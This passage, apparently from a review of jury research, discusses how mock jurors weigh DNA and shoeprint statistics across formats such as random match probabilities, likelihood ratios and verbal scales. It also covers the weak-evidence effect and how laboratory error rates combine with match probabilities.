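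Some findings do not fit the proposed border. Jonathan Koehler found no consistent sensitivity in an experiment that compared 100 with 1,000, although the border lies between them. In a 2018 study by Thompson and colleagues, people chose the stronger of two statements, and 82% of those who compared random match probabilities recognized that 1 in 10 million was stronger than 1 in 100,000. People can evidently tell two large figures apart when they see them side by side, but a juror usually hears only one.

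The response scale may also create part of the pattern, because Ribeiro and colleagues recorded final beliefs as percentages. Someone who starts at even odds and follows Bayes' theorem should reach 99.8% with a likelihood ratio of 550 and 99.9998% with a ratio of 550,000, which would look the same on most graphs. But that person should reach 83% with a ratio of 5 and 98% with a ratio of 55, so rounding near 100% cannot explain why participants treated those two ratios alike.

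### How much of the shortfall comes from the questionnaire

The maximum effective likelihood ratio of 9,801 on a scale of whole percentages applies only to a participant who starts at 1%. The limit is much lower for everyone else:

| Starting estimate | Largest effective likelihood ratio the scale allows | Final estimate if the effective likelihood ratio is 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9,801 | 9% |
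| 20% | 396 | 71% |
| 50% | 99 | 91% |
| 80% | 25 | 98% |

With a likelihood ratio of 1 million, all four people should end above 99.9%. If the effective likelihood ratio is only 10, the person who starts at 80% ends at 98%, and few jurors would reach a different verdict because of the remaining two points. The person who starts at 1% ends at 9%, which is far too low. It is therefore hard to infer much about verdicts from a median effective likelihood ratio below 10 without knowing where participants began.

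The scale cannot be the whole explanation. Nance and Morris found that people gave too little weight to evidence with a likelihood ratio of 25, which should take someone from 50% to 96%, well within the scale. Thompson and Newman's participants also fell far short of the Bayesian result when they could state odds as high as they liked. On the scale whose steps grow tenfold, their answers came much closer to that result for DNA but not for shoeprints. Thompson and Newman suggest that people find it easier to check a box with a high number than to think of one.

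Some researchers take prior odds from one group of participants, who never hear the expert, and posterior odds from another. Morrison and colleagues question whether this is valid. Averaging each group's answers can make people seem to give the evidence too little weight even when they weigh it correctly. Suppose one person starts at 10% and another at 90%, and both correctly apply a likelihood ratio of 9. They end at 50% and 98.8%, so their average rises from 50% to 74%, which implies a likelihood ratio of only about 3. Medians avoid this problem if the two groups are alike, and Morrison and colleagues used medians for Nance and Morris's studies, so averaging cannot explain those results.

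Jurors' starting estimates are shaky. Tribe doubted that jurors could turn partial certainty into a number, and pointed out that 50% might mean "I have no idea" to one juror and "it was one of these two men" to another. Researchers calculate the effective likelihood ratio by dividing the final odds by the starting odds, so errors in the starting odds carry over into the ratio.

### Whose likelihood ratio should jurors use?

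Even with perfect measurements, a low effective likelihood ratio may reflect distrust of the laboratory, like that of the juror Anna in the earlier example. In their 2025 videotaped experiment, Thompson and colleagues asked participants whether the expert was qualified, credible, trustworthy and unbiased, and whether the methods were valid. Participants who rated the testimony more favorably gave it more weight.

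Tribe's formula shows how far distrust could justify discounting a match. Suppose a juror thinks that 1 innocent suspect in 100 would match for some reason other than coincidence, such as a frame-up or a laboratory mix-up. She should treat a likelihood ratio of 4.5 as 4.3, one of 450 as 82, and one of 495,000 as 100. Her responses would level off at high ratios, much as those of Martire's participants did, without any error on her part. But she could justify treating a ratio of 1 million as 10 only if she believed that 1 innocent suspect in 10 would match for such reasons.

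A false-match rate of about 14% would roughly reproduce Nance and Morris's medians for random-match probabilities of both 1 in 25 and 1 in 40,000. But this fits one adjustable number to only two results, and it assumes that participants greatly distrusted the reported match. As Kaye and colleagues note, some participants in the later study heard that the false positive probability was 1 in 1,000, so they would have had to reject the expert's own figure. Thompson and Newman compared the weight participants gave the evidence with the weight implied by their own estimates of such risks, and found that they gave DNA about the right weight but shoeprints too little.

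Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, object to using the expert's likelihood ratio as the benchmark for how much jurors should revise their odds. Bayes' theorem describes how a person should revise her own odds with her own likelihood ratio, and they argue that nothing in the theory justifies using someone else's. The denominator of the ratio depends on who else might have left the trace and how plausible the juror finds each of them, which the expert does not know.

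Suppose a hair from a crime scene matches the defendant's mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit from their mothers, and 1 person in 5,000 has the same type. The expert reports a likelihood ratio of 5,000. But a brother would normally have the same type. If a juror thinks there is a 5% chance that the brother left the hair, assuming the defendant did not, then the probability of a match if the defendant did not leave it is about 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.0002, or 5%. Her likelihood ratio is about 20, so she gives the match 250 times less weight than the expert does, even though she accepts everything the expert said about the DNA.

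Lund and Iyer accept that a juror may adopt the expert's figure if it is close enough to her own. To help jurors judge whether it is close enough, they want experts to show how much the figure changes under different reasonable assumptions. In their view, orthodoxy measures only whether jurors agree with the expert, and disagreement is not necessarily a mistake. This seems right for a juror who thinks a brother could be the source of the evidence. The argument is weaker for jurors who give a likelihood ratio of 5 the same weight as one of 55, or who would pick the same box on any scale, because those responses do not seem to come from a personal assessment of the evidence.

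Morrison and colleagues, who favor reporting likelihood ratios, propose a way to distinguish jurors who misunderstand an expert's figure from jurors who disagree with it. Researchers would ask participants for their actual posterior odds and for the odds they would reach by applying Bayes' theorem to the figure. A juror who answered 5 to 1 to the first question and 3,000 to 1 to the second, when 3,000 to 1 was correct, would have understood the figure and decided not to trust it.

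## How the format of a DNA statistic changes jurors' judgments

The words an expert uses to describe a match can affect jurors' judgments. In Thompson and Schumann's robbery experiment, describing a match as having "a 2% chance if he were innocent" led to higher estimates of guilt than saying that "2% of people" would match. A format effect occurs when people judge the same evidence differently because of its presentation alone.

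### One match in several formats

Suppose again that a suspect's DNA matches a trace and the random match probability is 1 in 1,000. An expert could report the match in any of these ways:

| Format | What the expert says |
| --- | --- |
| Probability about the suspect | If he were not the source, there would be a 0.1% chance that he would match. |
| Frequency among other people | 1 in 1,000 people would match. |
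| Exclusion percentage | The test would rule out 99.9% of people. |
| Count | In a town of 10,000, about 10 other people would match. |
| Likelihood ratio | The match is 1,000 times more likely if he is the source than if a random person is. |
| Updated odds | If the odds that he is the source were 3 to 2 before the test, they are now 1,500 to 1. |

The statements contain the same information about the match as long as the true source is certain to match. Updated odds are the most convenient for jurors because the expert does the multiplication. Taroni and Aitken tried this format with a likelihood ratio of 50, which turned odds of 3 to 2 into 75 to 1. But the expert has to assume the starting odds, which are for the jury to judge from the rest of the evidence.

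Experts can also leave out the number. In *What is Successful Communication of Scientific Findings?*, Martire words one shoeprint finding in four ways. Two use numbers, one uses the phrase "strong support", and one states that the suspect's left shoe made the impression. The last is a much bigger claim than the others, because a 1-in-1,000 statistic alone cannot establish that this shoe made the print.

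An expert can state a DNA statistic as a percentage or as a frequency such as "1 in 1,000", and can apply it to the suspect or to other people. For example, "0.1% of people would match" is a percentage about other people, and "he had 1 chance in 1,000 of matching by coincidence" is a frequency about the suspect. These two differences are easy to confuse, and many experiments change both at once.

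### Koehler's experiments

Jonathan Koehler, who consulted for the defense in O. J. Simpson's murder trial, did much of the early research on format effects. His article *Conveying the Probative Value of DNA* (1996) lists frequencies that the prosecution introduced during one afternoon of that trial, including 1 in 4, 1 in 570 and 1 in 69,000. According to Kaye and colleagues, mock jurors in the article's experiment reacted differently to a frequency of 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 than to a likelihood ratio of the same strength.

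Koehler then compared a percentage about the suspect with a frequency about other people. According to Newswise's *Conviction or Acquittal?* (1998), an announcement from the University of Texas, one group of mock jurors heard percentages such as 0.1% and 0.0000001%, worded to highlight the suspect's chance of matching by coincidence. The other group heard the equivalent frequencies, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1 billion, worded to highlight the chance that others would match. The two versions of the case differed by only one sentence. Times Higher Education reported that 56% of the first group thought the defendant was 99% likely to be the source, compared with 10% of the second group. Many in the second group put the chance below 1%.

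Either answer could be right for a match probability of 1 in 1,000, so the percentage did not necessarily mislead people. A juror who thought the suspect had a 10% chance of being the source before the test should end at 99%. A juror should end below 1% only if she started below about 1 in 100,000, which is reasonable if the suspect lives in a large city and nothing else points to him. With a match probability of 1 in 1 billion, an answer below 1% would require a starting chance of less than 1 in 99 billion. Far fewer people than that are alive, so only distrust of the laboratory or the police could justify such an answer. But both groups judged the same case, so differences in the evidence cannot explain the gap between them.

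This comparison cannot show whether the percentage or the focus on the suspect made the match more convincing. An experiment by Martire helps a little, because both of its statements were about other people. She used wording from *Aytugrul v The Queen*, a 2012 Australian High Court case. Participants who read that 99.9375% of people "will not share" a DNA profile put the chance that the defendant was the source at 91.2%, or odds of about 10 to 1. Those who read that 1 in 1,600 "will share" it put the chance at 71.5%, or about 2.5 to 1, although the two statements are equivalent. Evidently a match can become more convincing without any mention of the suspect's own chance of matching.

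### Exemplar cueing

Koehler and Macchi explain these results with exemplar cueing theory, which holds that the weight people give to a rare event depends on how easily they can imagine examples of it. A juror who hears that "1 in 1,000 people would match" can imagine another person who matches, and in a city of 500,000 she can imagine 500 of them, so the DNA seems to point to many people. Hearing that there is "a 0.1% chance that he would match by coincidence" doesn't bring anyone else to mind.

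In their 2004 experiments, Koehler and Macchi presented the same proportion as 0.1 out of 100, 1 out of 1,000 and 2 out of 2,000. A tenth of a person is hard to picture, so the theory predicts that "0.1 out of 100" will make the match more persuasive than the versions with whole people. According to Thompson and Newman, research by Koehler and his colleagues shows that people give a match significantly less weight when the wording makes it easier to imagine that someone else could match.

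The theory also implies that wording should matter less for very rare profiles. With a match probability of 1 in 1 billion, the expected number of coincidental matches in a city of 500,000 is 0.0005, so jurors have no other matching people to imagine.

Other psychologists, including Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage, argue that people reason more accurately with frequencies than with probabilities. This is compatible with the previous view, though the two sound opposed. In the town of 10,000, a juror who imagines the ten other matching people and has no other evidence will correctly conclude that the suspect has about a 9% chance of being the source. If she also knows that police found the victim's wallet in his pocket, imagining those ten people may distract her from this evidence, which applies to none of them. Frequencies help jurors remember that other people match, but jurors still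 have to consider whether anything else connects those people to the crime.

In a 2003 study by Samuel Lindsey and colleagues, participants came closer to the correct probability when they received frequencies with the expected numbers of true and false matches. Besides rewording the statistic, this format gave participants part of the calculation already done.

*The innocent v the fickle few* (Cowley-Cunningham, 2017) tested exemplar cueing, wording that prompts people to imagine others who might match, in cases where other evidence contradicted the DNA. With this wording, the contradicting evidence significantly reduced judgments of guilt, even though it had the same objective strength as the match. In a second study, directions from the judge that prompted jurors to imagine other matches did not lead them to give the contradicting evidence more than its objective weight. Jurors did return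 fewer guilty verdicts when the judge told them to consider all possible explanations of the evidence.

### Nance and Morris's chart

In 2002, Nance and Morris published a comparison of formats for presenting a match statistic. Some participants received the statistic both as "1 in 25" and as 4% of the population, while others received a likelihood ratio of 25. Only some of those who received the likelihood ratio also saw a chart of starting and final probabilities. A juror who thought, before considering the match, that the suspect had a 20% chance of being the source would look up 20% and find 86%.

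The chart should therefore have left participants no arithmetic to do, but it did not bring them closer to the right answer. Given the study's median weights, someone who started at 20% would end between 51% and 57% with the chart and between 53% and 69% without it.

The chart may have failed because it helps only jurors who have a starting probability in mind and believe that the expert's figure accounts for everything that could have gone wrong.

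### DNA and shoeprints

Thompson and Newman tested whether the effect of a statistic's format depends on the kind of evidence. They recruited 541 American adults through Mechanical Turk, an online labor market, to read about a sexual assault in a woman's home. The defendant had been near the scene, but he did not fit the victim's first description and had a seemingly credible alibi. Participants first learned that forensic tests had been inconclusive, and only 3.6% voted guilty.

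Participants then had to suppose that tests linked the defendant to DNA on a bathroom faucet or to a shoeprint on a freshly waxed floor. An expert gave the strength of the link as a random match probability, a likelihood ratio or a verbal label. The figure was either 100, for which the label was "moderate support", or 1 million, for which it was "very strong support". Under cross-examination, the expert conceded that his figures did not cover laboratory errors or planted evidence.

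After the DNA evidence, 24.1% of participants voted guilty, compared with 9.9% after the shoeprint evidence. When the expert used a random match probability, the odds of a guilty verdict were about four times as high for 1 in 1 million as for 1 in 100. The strength of the evidence did not significantly affect verdicts when the expert used a likelihood ratio or a verbal label. Thompson and Newman describe this lack of effect as limited to shoeprints, but the analysis behind these verdict results combined both kinds of evidence.

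The contrast between DNA and shoeprints is clearer in participants' odds of guilt. Participants who judged DNA gave stronger evidence more weight in every format. Those who judged the shoeprint did so only with a random match probability, as their average effective likelihood ratios show:

| Expert's format for the shoeprint | Strength of 100, or "moderate" | Strength of 1 million, or "very strong" |
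| --- | --- | --- |
| Random match probability | 1.7 | 11.1 |
| Likelihood ratio | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Verbal label | 2.0 | 1.4 |

People showed no sign of finding the larger likelihood ratio more convincing. The apparent drop from 4.4 to 1.3 was not statistically significant, so they did not necessarily find it less convincing either.

Thompson and Newman suspect that participants considered how credible each kind of evidence was, as well as how likely an error was. People know from news reports and television that DNA often settles a case, but mass-produced shoes seem a poor way to identify anyone. An expert who says that 1 pair of shoes in 1 million would leave such a print appears to have counted shoes, while "a million times more likely" may sound like a conclusion without evidence. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not measure credibility. Participants adjusted the expert's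 figures to fit their own expectations. When he said that 1 person in 100 would match the DNA, they put the chance of a coincidental match at just under 1 in 1,000, on average. For shoeprints, they thought a coincidental match was more likely than he said.

The effect of format also depended on the answer scale. About half of the participants gave odds, and the others used the scale whose steps grow tenfold. On the tenfold scale, participants moved up by an average of 2.1 steps for DNA and 0.9 for shoeprints, and by 2.1 steps for the stronger evidence and 1.0 for the weaker, but the format made no significant difference. The verdicts and odds suggest that random match probabilities work better for shoeprints, but the answers on the tenfold scale do not. The verdicts and odds are not fully independent, because participants who voted guilty had to say how many times more likely guilt was than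 innocence, and those who voted not guilty had to say the reverse.

### Experiments that found no difference

Goos, Silverman and colleagues (2002), in *Influence of Probabilistic Statements on the Evaluation of the Significance*, found that the format of the DNA evidence had no significant effect on ratings of guilt. They gave 369 psychology students in Toronto a circumstantial case assembled from real Canadian trials. Depending on the version, the expert reported the frequency of the DNA profile, gave its random match probability or stated that the sample came from the defendant. The result was the same whether students read the material or listened to it.

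With that many students, the study would probably have detected a gap as wide as Koehler's, though it could have missed a small one. But Koehler's most persuasive wording was about the suspect's own chance of matching, whereas a random match probability is about a stranger's. He also asked who the source of the DNA was, while Goos and colleagues asked about guilt, which depends on much more than the source. It is more surprising that a flat statement that the DNA was the defendant's had no more effect than a statistic. Perhaps the students took any DNA match as proof of identity, in which case the wording could change little. Thompson and Newman's participants showed a milder form of this faith in DNA, since they thought coincidental matches were rarer than the expert had said.

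In a 2021 study, Agnes Bali, Kristy Martire and Gary Edmond showed each participant several formats. Participants judged several suspects, each with a different piece of evidence, and gave a probability before and after the expert's testimony. In the comparison that Morrison and colleagues reanalyzed, the evidence had a strength of 100, which the expert expressed as a random match probability, a likelihood ratio or a verbal label. The median effective likelihood ratio was below 10 in every format, individual answers varied widely, and no format was clearly closer to the correct weight. Testing the same people on every format removes differences between people, but participants could compare the formats and perhaps notice that they should answer alike, which a juror in a trial with one expert cannot do.

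Bali and Martire (2025) came closer to a juror's task by asking participants to judge an entire expert report. The strength of the evidence was 1,000, presented in the same three kinds of format. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much weight they would give the whole report in deciding the suspect's guilt. Wording that matters a great deal when judged alone may matter less as one line in a report. However, these ratings cannot be converted into effective likelihood ratios, so we can't tell from them whether people gave the evidence the right weight. Morrison and colleagues, who include this paper among the 17 they reviewed, found no clear evidence that people treat some formats as equivalent but not others.

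### Format effects in realistic trials

In all but two of those 17 papers, participants read the testimony, whereas real jurors hear it, along with the opposing lawyer's version. In Kaye and colleagues' experiment, 480 people who had reported for jury duty in Delaware watched a 70-minute videotaped robbery trial and deliberated in groups of eight. The prosecution's expert said that mitochondrial DNA from hairs in the robber's sweatshirt would exclude 99.98% of white men. On cross-examination he agreed that six white men in the area could be the source. A defense expert disputed his method and raised the number to about 57.

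The jurors heard an impressive exclusion percentage and then a count of other men who could have left the hairs. They were not overwhelmed by the percentage, and most accepted the defense's criticism of it. Many also tended to agree with the defense lawyer that the match was worthless because dozens of men might share it. Every juror heard both formats, so the experiment can't measure the effect of either one. The lawyers' arguments were also unequal, since the defense lawyer argued the defense attorney's fallacy outright while the prosecution avoided the prosecutor's fallacy.

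Jurors given two formats do not necessarily use both. In the second experiment of *Diagnostic Information Versus Likelihood Ratios*, 499 participants received a likelihood ratio together with diagnostic information, and they tended to discount the likelihood ratio. A fingerprint study by Glenn Langenburg and colleagues gave mock jurors a likelihood ratio of 250,000, the corresponding frequency, and the number of people expected to share the features, including 21 in Minnesota and 28,000 in the world. Because every juror received all three, the study could not compare the formats.

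No experiment has compared Koehler's wordings in a long trial with competent lawyers on both sides. A format effect seems most likely to persist when the other side doesn't restate the number. That fits Schumann and Thompson's videotaped trial, in which the prosecutor's fallacy raised convictions only when the defense didn't respond to it.

### Why no format is best

Koehler's findings can help a prosecutor choose a persuasive format, but a court wants jurors to give the evidence the right weight. A format that raises jurors' estimates is an improvement only if those estimates were too low, which depends on the rest of the case. The ranking of formats also depends on how comprehension is measured. In Thompson and Newman's study, the random match probability produced the greatest sensitivity to shoeprint evidence, yet 78% of those who received it accepted at least one statement of the prosecutor's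 fallacy, compared with 26% of those who received a verbal label. That comparison favors the verbal labels, because the fallacious statements contained numbers that people in the verbal group had never heard.

Participants were more likely to accept a fallacy when it sounded like the statistic they had heard. After hearing a likelihood ratio, 91% accepted the claim that the evidence was 100 or 1 million times more likely to have come from the defendant than from a random source, compared with 57% after a random match probability. But 75% accepted the claim that there was only 1 chance in 100 or 1 million of another source after a random match probability, compared with 62% after a likelihood ratio. A study that tests only one of these claims could therefore make either format look worse, depending on the claim.

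The random match probability seemed to help most with shoeprints, but it has another drawback there because it ignores the variation among prints from the same shoe. Morrison and colleagues, who favor likelihood ratios for such evidence, conclude that existing studies do not show how best to present these ratios. None of the papers they reviewed tested a likelihood ratio expressed in words, such as "much more probable if the suspect's shoe made the print".

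A clear statement about the source of DNA can also mislead jurors when the dispute is about how the DNA got there. Kennedy and Champod (2026), in *Current state*, warn that people may apply the strength of a DNA comparison to that separate question. They cite Farah Jama, whom an Australian court wrongly convicted of rape when the only incriminating evidence was a DNA match. The profile on the swab matched his, but his DNA had got there through contamination in a hospital examination room. Stating the match as a frequency instead of a percentage would not have revealed the contamination to the jury.

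## Verbal scales of evidence strength and the weak-evidence effect

Many forensic examiners have no statistic to report in the formats that Koehler and others compared. Laboratories have databases of DNA profiles, but examiners who compare shoeprints, handwriting or faces often judge from experience how unusual a shared feature is. They can still roughly estimate the likelihood ratio, and many report it with a phrase from a verbal scale, which assigns a phrase to each range of likelihood ratios.

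### Turning ratios into words

According to *Discussion on how to implement a verbal scale in a forensic laboratory* (Marquis, Biedermann and colleagues, 2016), the British forensic scientist Ian Evett proposed a verbal scale for forensic work in 1987. He based it on Harold Jeffreys's 1939 book *Theory of Probability*. The version below follows a 2015 guideline from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI), and Morrison and colleagues give two sets of wording for it. H1 means the suspect is the source, and H2 means someone else is.

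| Likelihood ratio | Support wording: the observations provide… | Likelihood ratio in words: the observations are… |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 to 2 | no support for either hypothesis | about equally probable under H1 and H2 |
| 2 to 10 | weak support for H1 relative to H2 | slightly more probable if H1 is true |
| 10 to 100 | moderate support | more probable |
| 100 to 1,000 | moderately strong support | appreciably more probable |
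| 1,000 to 10,000 | strong support | much more probable |
| 10,000 to 1 million | very strong support | far more probable |
| over 1 million | extremely strong support | exceedingly more probable |

The boundaries between categories are conventions that vary between organizations. On the 2009 scale of the Association of Forensic Science Providers, which represents laboratories in the United Kingdom and Ireland, "weak or limited" support begins just above 1. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 therefore counts as weak support on that scale but as no support on the ENFSI scale.

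When Marquis and colleagues were choosing a scale for their own laboratory, they collected the arguments for using words. An expert can say that the findings support one hypothesis over another without saying that a hypothesis is probably true, which is for the jury to decide. Words also avoid suggesting a calculation that nobody made, and people generally prefer words to numbers when they face uncertainty. The worry about false precision is reasonable, since handwriting examiners in one study that Morrison and colleagues cite misjudged how often particular features occur by an average of 20 percentage points. But turning a bad estimate into "moderate support" does not correct it, and it hides the estimate from the jury.

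Official support for verbal scales remains strong. Morrison and colleagues list the 2025 edition of ISO 21043, the international forensic standard, among the documents that favor verbal expressions, alongside or in place of numbers. Another part of the standard recommends showing the whole scale to the reader. The Forensic Science Regulator's guidance for England and Wales, *Forensic science activities* (2026), accepts likelihood ratios in numerical or descriptive form. In the United States, SWGDAM, a working group on DNA analysis, recommends a single scale so that laboratories use the same words for the same numbers.

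Verbal scales can give the same label to evidence of very different strength. In the town of 10,000 people, a suspect whom nothing else singles out starts at odds of 1 to 9,999. A likelihood ratio of 10,000 takes him to about even odds, and one just below 1 million takes him to about 100 to 1, or 99%. Both count as "very strong support", so a juror who hears only the phrase can't tell whether the probability is about 50% or 99%. Jurors also can't work out the combined strength of two findings from the phrases alone. Two independent findings that are each "moderate" are "moderately strong" together if both have likelihood ratios of 12, which multiply to 144, but "strong" if both have ratios of 90, which multiply to 8,100.

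A scale also depends on examiners picking the right phrase. Aggadi, Moreton and Busey (2026), in *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, reanalyzed tests in which facial examiners judged whether two photographs showed the same person. For one pair, 30 of 57 examiners chose the top rating, "strong support" for the same person. From the whole group's answers, the researchers estimated a likelihood ratio of about 27, which is "moderate" on the ENFSI scale. This was the highest ratio for any of the 20 pairs in that test. They conclude that the language of facial comparison may overstate the evidence by several orders of magnitude. Twenty pairs is a small sample, and the examiners were rating their confidence without committing to a figure. Still, 27 is far below the 1,000 that "strong support" implies on some scales.

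### Evidence that moves belief the wrong way

The weak-evidence effect occurs when a juror takes weak evidence for a hypothesis as evidence against it. It differs from underweighting, in which the juror moves in the right direction but not far enough. Suppose a juror thinks guilt is as likely as not and hears evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4.5. By Bayes' theorem, she should now think the probability of guilt is 82%. If she ends at 60%, she has underweighted the evidence, and her effective likelihood ratio is 1.5. If she ends at 43%, she shows the weak-evidence effect. Her effective likelihood ratio is 0.75, and the prosecution would have done better without the expert's testimony.

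Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013), in *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, found this reversal in two experiments with students and people recruited online. In the first, 494 participants read a summary of a theft trial. Before and after reading an expert's evidence about a shoeprint, they said whether the defendant was more likely to be guilty or not guilty, and how many times more likely. The expert gave the strength of the evidence either as a likelihood ratio (4.5, 450 or 495,000) or as the matching phrase from the Association of Forensic Science Providers' scale ("weak or limited", "moderately strong" or "very strong").

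Participants became slightly more inclined to think the defendant guilty when given the number 4.5, as they should have, but less inclined when given the phrase "weak or limited". Perkins writes in *Helping jurors understand forensic reports* that over half of the participants responded to the phrase this way, and Martire's slides give a split of 61% to 39%. The slides also show an average effective likelihood ratio of 0.75 for this phrase, the figure used in the example above. The stronger phrases moved belief only slightly in the right direction, with effective ratios of 1.18 and 1.33. A juror who began at even odds would have ended with no more than a 57% probability of guilt, when the expert's figures implied more than 99%.

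The second experiment, with 411 participants, used the same trial but varied which side the expert's evidence favored. Weak evidence for guilt again lowered belief in guilt, mainly when the expert stated its strength in words. Weak evidence for innocence did not raise belief in guilt.

In 2014 Martire's group tested whether a better presentation could prevent the reversal. They gave 404 people a summary of a burglary trial in which the expert's evidence was either weak, with a likelihood ratio of 5.5, or strong. Some participants received the number and others the phrase. A third group received the phrase with the whole scale and its number ranges, and a fourth saw a cross on a line that ran from "in favour of Hypothesis 2" through "neutral" to "in favour of Hypothesis 1". For weak evidence, the cross stood just to the right of neutral. Morrison and colleagues report how many people moved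 the wrong way:

| How the expert expressed the weak evidence | Participants showing the weak-evidence effect |
| --- | --- |
| Phrase alone | 64% |
| Cross on a line | 38% |
| Phrase with the whole scale | 32% |
| Number | 13% |

Some of these people may not have been paying attention, a possibility Thompson and colleagues raised about similar answers in their own online experiment. But inattention should be about as common in every group, so it can't account for much more than the 13% in the group that saw a number. Showing the whole scale halved the rate of reversal for the phrase, which gives some support to the ISO recommendation. However, people who saw the scale came no closer to the correct weight than those who saw only the number, and a third of them still reversed the evidence.

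The weak-evidence effect matters most when a case rests on several modest findings. Three independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 4.5, have a combined ratio of about 91, which would take a juror from even odds to a probability of 99%. If she instead treated each finding as slight evidence against the proposition, with an effective ratio of 0.75, she would end at 30%. This example is hypothetical, since no one seems to have tested whether jurors reverse one weak finding after another.

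### Why weak support might backfire

The weak-evidence effect also occurs outside court and without the word "weak". Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman found it in ordinary predictions, and Brown University (2011) announced the result as a warning for marketers and politicians. In an example described in *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, participants estimated the chance that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. Those who first read that the Senate had passed a bill offering buyers a $250 tax credit gave lower estimates than those who had not, although other people who saw only the sentence about the credit rated it as evidence for wider adoption.

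Fernbach told ABC News (2011) that people focus too much on the weak item and are less likely to bring in other facts. New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) describes another of the questions, which asked whether Republicans would win the House of Representatives in 2010, after telling some people that one Republican candidate in Colorado had won a newspaper's endorsement. Someone who thinks about that endorsement may forget the national trend, which is a much better reason to expect a Republican win. In a trial, a juror who concentrates on a poor shoeprint might likewise forget that the defendant had the stolen goods. This explanation fits Martire's results less well, because the number 4.5 is as weak and as distracting as the phrase, yet it rarely backfired. Fernbach's participants also had to answer quickly, whereas jurors have days.

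A listener may instead reason about why the speaker chose this piece of evidence. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) relates the effect to models of such social reasoning. If a prosecutor offers weak evidence, she probably has nothing stronger. Suppose a juror thinks that the prosecution's best evidence would be weak in 10% of cases against guilty defendants and in 50% of cases against innocent ones. Learning that it is weak then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2, which lowers a 50% probability of guilt to 17%. The juror's reasoning is valid if these assumptions are right. Applying it to the shoeprint itself would be a mistake, though, because an examiner does not choose among findings to make a case, and a faint print is weak evidence whoever left it.

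Martire and colleagues think their results support an explanation based on such expectations, and it fits the difference between prosecution and defense evidence well. Jurors expect the prosecution to prove its case, so weak proof is disappointing. They expect much less from the defense, which does not have to prove anything. Expectations would also explain why the cross on the line backfired for 38% of people, even though the line did not contain the word "weak". The number 4.5 may avoid the weak-evidence effect because few people know what a good likelihood ratio looks like, and "4.5 times more likely" sounds like an increase.

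Berger and Stoel (2018), in *Response to "a study of the perception of verbal expressions"*, offer a different explanation, based on the prosecutor's fallacy. Someone who mistakes the strength of the evidence for the probability of the hypothesis will take "weak support for the prosecution's account" to mean that the prosecution's account is improbable and the defense's is therefore probable. The expert would then seem to have testified for the defense, and a fallacy that usually helps the prosecution would hurt it. But the same misreading should turn weak support for innocence into a sign of guilt, and Martire's second experiment did not find that.

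The wording of the scale may also contribute. The Association of Forensic Science Providers' phrases name only one hypothesis, as in "weak support for H1". Without a rival hypothesis to compare with H1, a juror may take the phrase as a judgment on the prosecution's case. Naming both hypotheses would make it clearer that the evidence still favors one of them, but Morrison and colleagues describe no experiment that tested this change alone.

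### Whether "support" expresses a likelihood ratio

Morrison and colleagues object to the support wording even when it names both hypotheses. They consider "much more probable if H1 were true than if H2 were true" a likelihood ratio in words, but not "strong support for H1 relative to H2", which does not refer to the probability of the observations under either hypothesis. Either phrase gets a definite meaning only from the numbers that a particular scale attaches to it, so they recommend that experts never use words alone.

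People who use the scales mostly agree about the numbers but disagree about the words. Berger and Stoel, of the Netherlands Forensic Institute, replied to an experiment by Arscott and colleagues in which participants placed a verbal expression on a column of 20 dots running from "no support" to "conclusive". They object that the participants were not told what the expressions meant, although the guidelines require laboratories to define each one numerically. Once a laboratory has done so, "strong support" is a technical term for a particular range of likelihood ratios. Berger and Stoel see words as an option when an expert's opinion does not come from a calculation, as in most cases.

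The model statement in *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* gives the likelihood ratio, then explains what it means for the two hypotheses, and then describes the support as "strong". The Forensic Science Regulator likewise explains the level of support by comparing how probable the observations are under each hypothesis. Its suggested text for reports adds that support for one hypothesis does not necessarily make it more likely than the other, since that depends on the rest of the evidence. Marquis and colleagues would also never give the verbal phrase alone, but they oppose printing the whole scale because they worry it makes people judge the findings relative to those in other cases.

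These replies answer the objection for a reader who has the definition and uses it. A juror who hears "strong support" without a definition has only the everyday meaning of the words. *Perception problems of the verbal scale* (2014) reports serious misunderstandings among 400 volunteers who rated such phrases in excerpts from expert statements. Lawyers may not do much better. Marquis and colleagues describe an experiment in which Sjerps and Biesheuvel showed lawyers several scales. One scale graded the hypotheses instead of the evidence, and none of the lawyers noticed the error.

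Evett originally hoped that talk of support would keep people from confusing the evidence with the hypothesis, but the results have been mixed. Thompson and Newman's verbal group accepted the prosecutor's fallacy less often than the groups given numbers. In the 2021 study by Bali, Martire and Edmond, however, 84% of participants who received support statements failed to spot the fallacy, compared with 93% after a likelihood ratio and 74% after a random match probability.

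No published experiment appears to have tested the wording that Morrison and colleagues consider a true verbal likelihood ratio. Such a test could also help explain the weak-evidence effect. If people count weak prosecution evidence in the defendant's favor because the phrase names only one hypothesis, then "slightly more probable if his shoe made the print than if another shoe did" should eliminate the effect. If they do so because they expected the prosecution to have stronger evidence, the effect should be just as large with the new wording.

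## Combining laboratory error rates with match probabilities

A random match probability covers only the chance that an innocent person matches by coincidence. It doesn't include the risk that a laboratory reports a false match because someone swapped two tubes, contaminated a sample or misread a result. Reiser (2015), in *The Impact of Narrative Consistency on Jurors' Utilization of DNA Evidence*, recounts the case of Timothy Durham, whom a jury convicted of raping a child in 1991. The prosecution had a tentative identification and a DNA match, while Durham had eleven alibi witnesses and time-stamped bank statements that put him in another state. More than three years later, a new test showed that his profile differed from the rapist's, which matched a convicted serial rapist.

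### Adding the two probabilities

Suppose the suspect did not leave the trace. The laboratory can still report a match in two ways:

1. His profile happens to be the same as the one in the trace, and the laboratory correctly reports this. The probability is the RMP.
2. His profile is different, which has a probability of 1 − RMP, and the laboratory reports a match by mistake. The probability of that mistake is the false positive rate.

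Only one of these can happen in a given test, so their probabilities add up:

P(reported match if he is not the source) = RMP + false positive rate × (1 − RMP)

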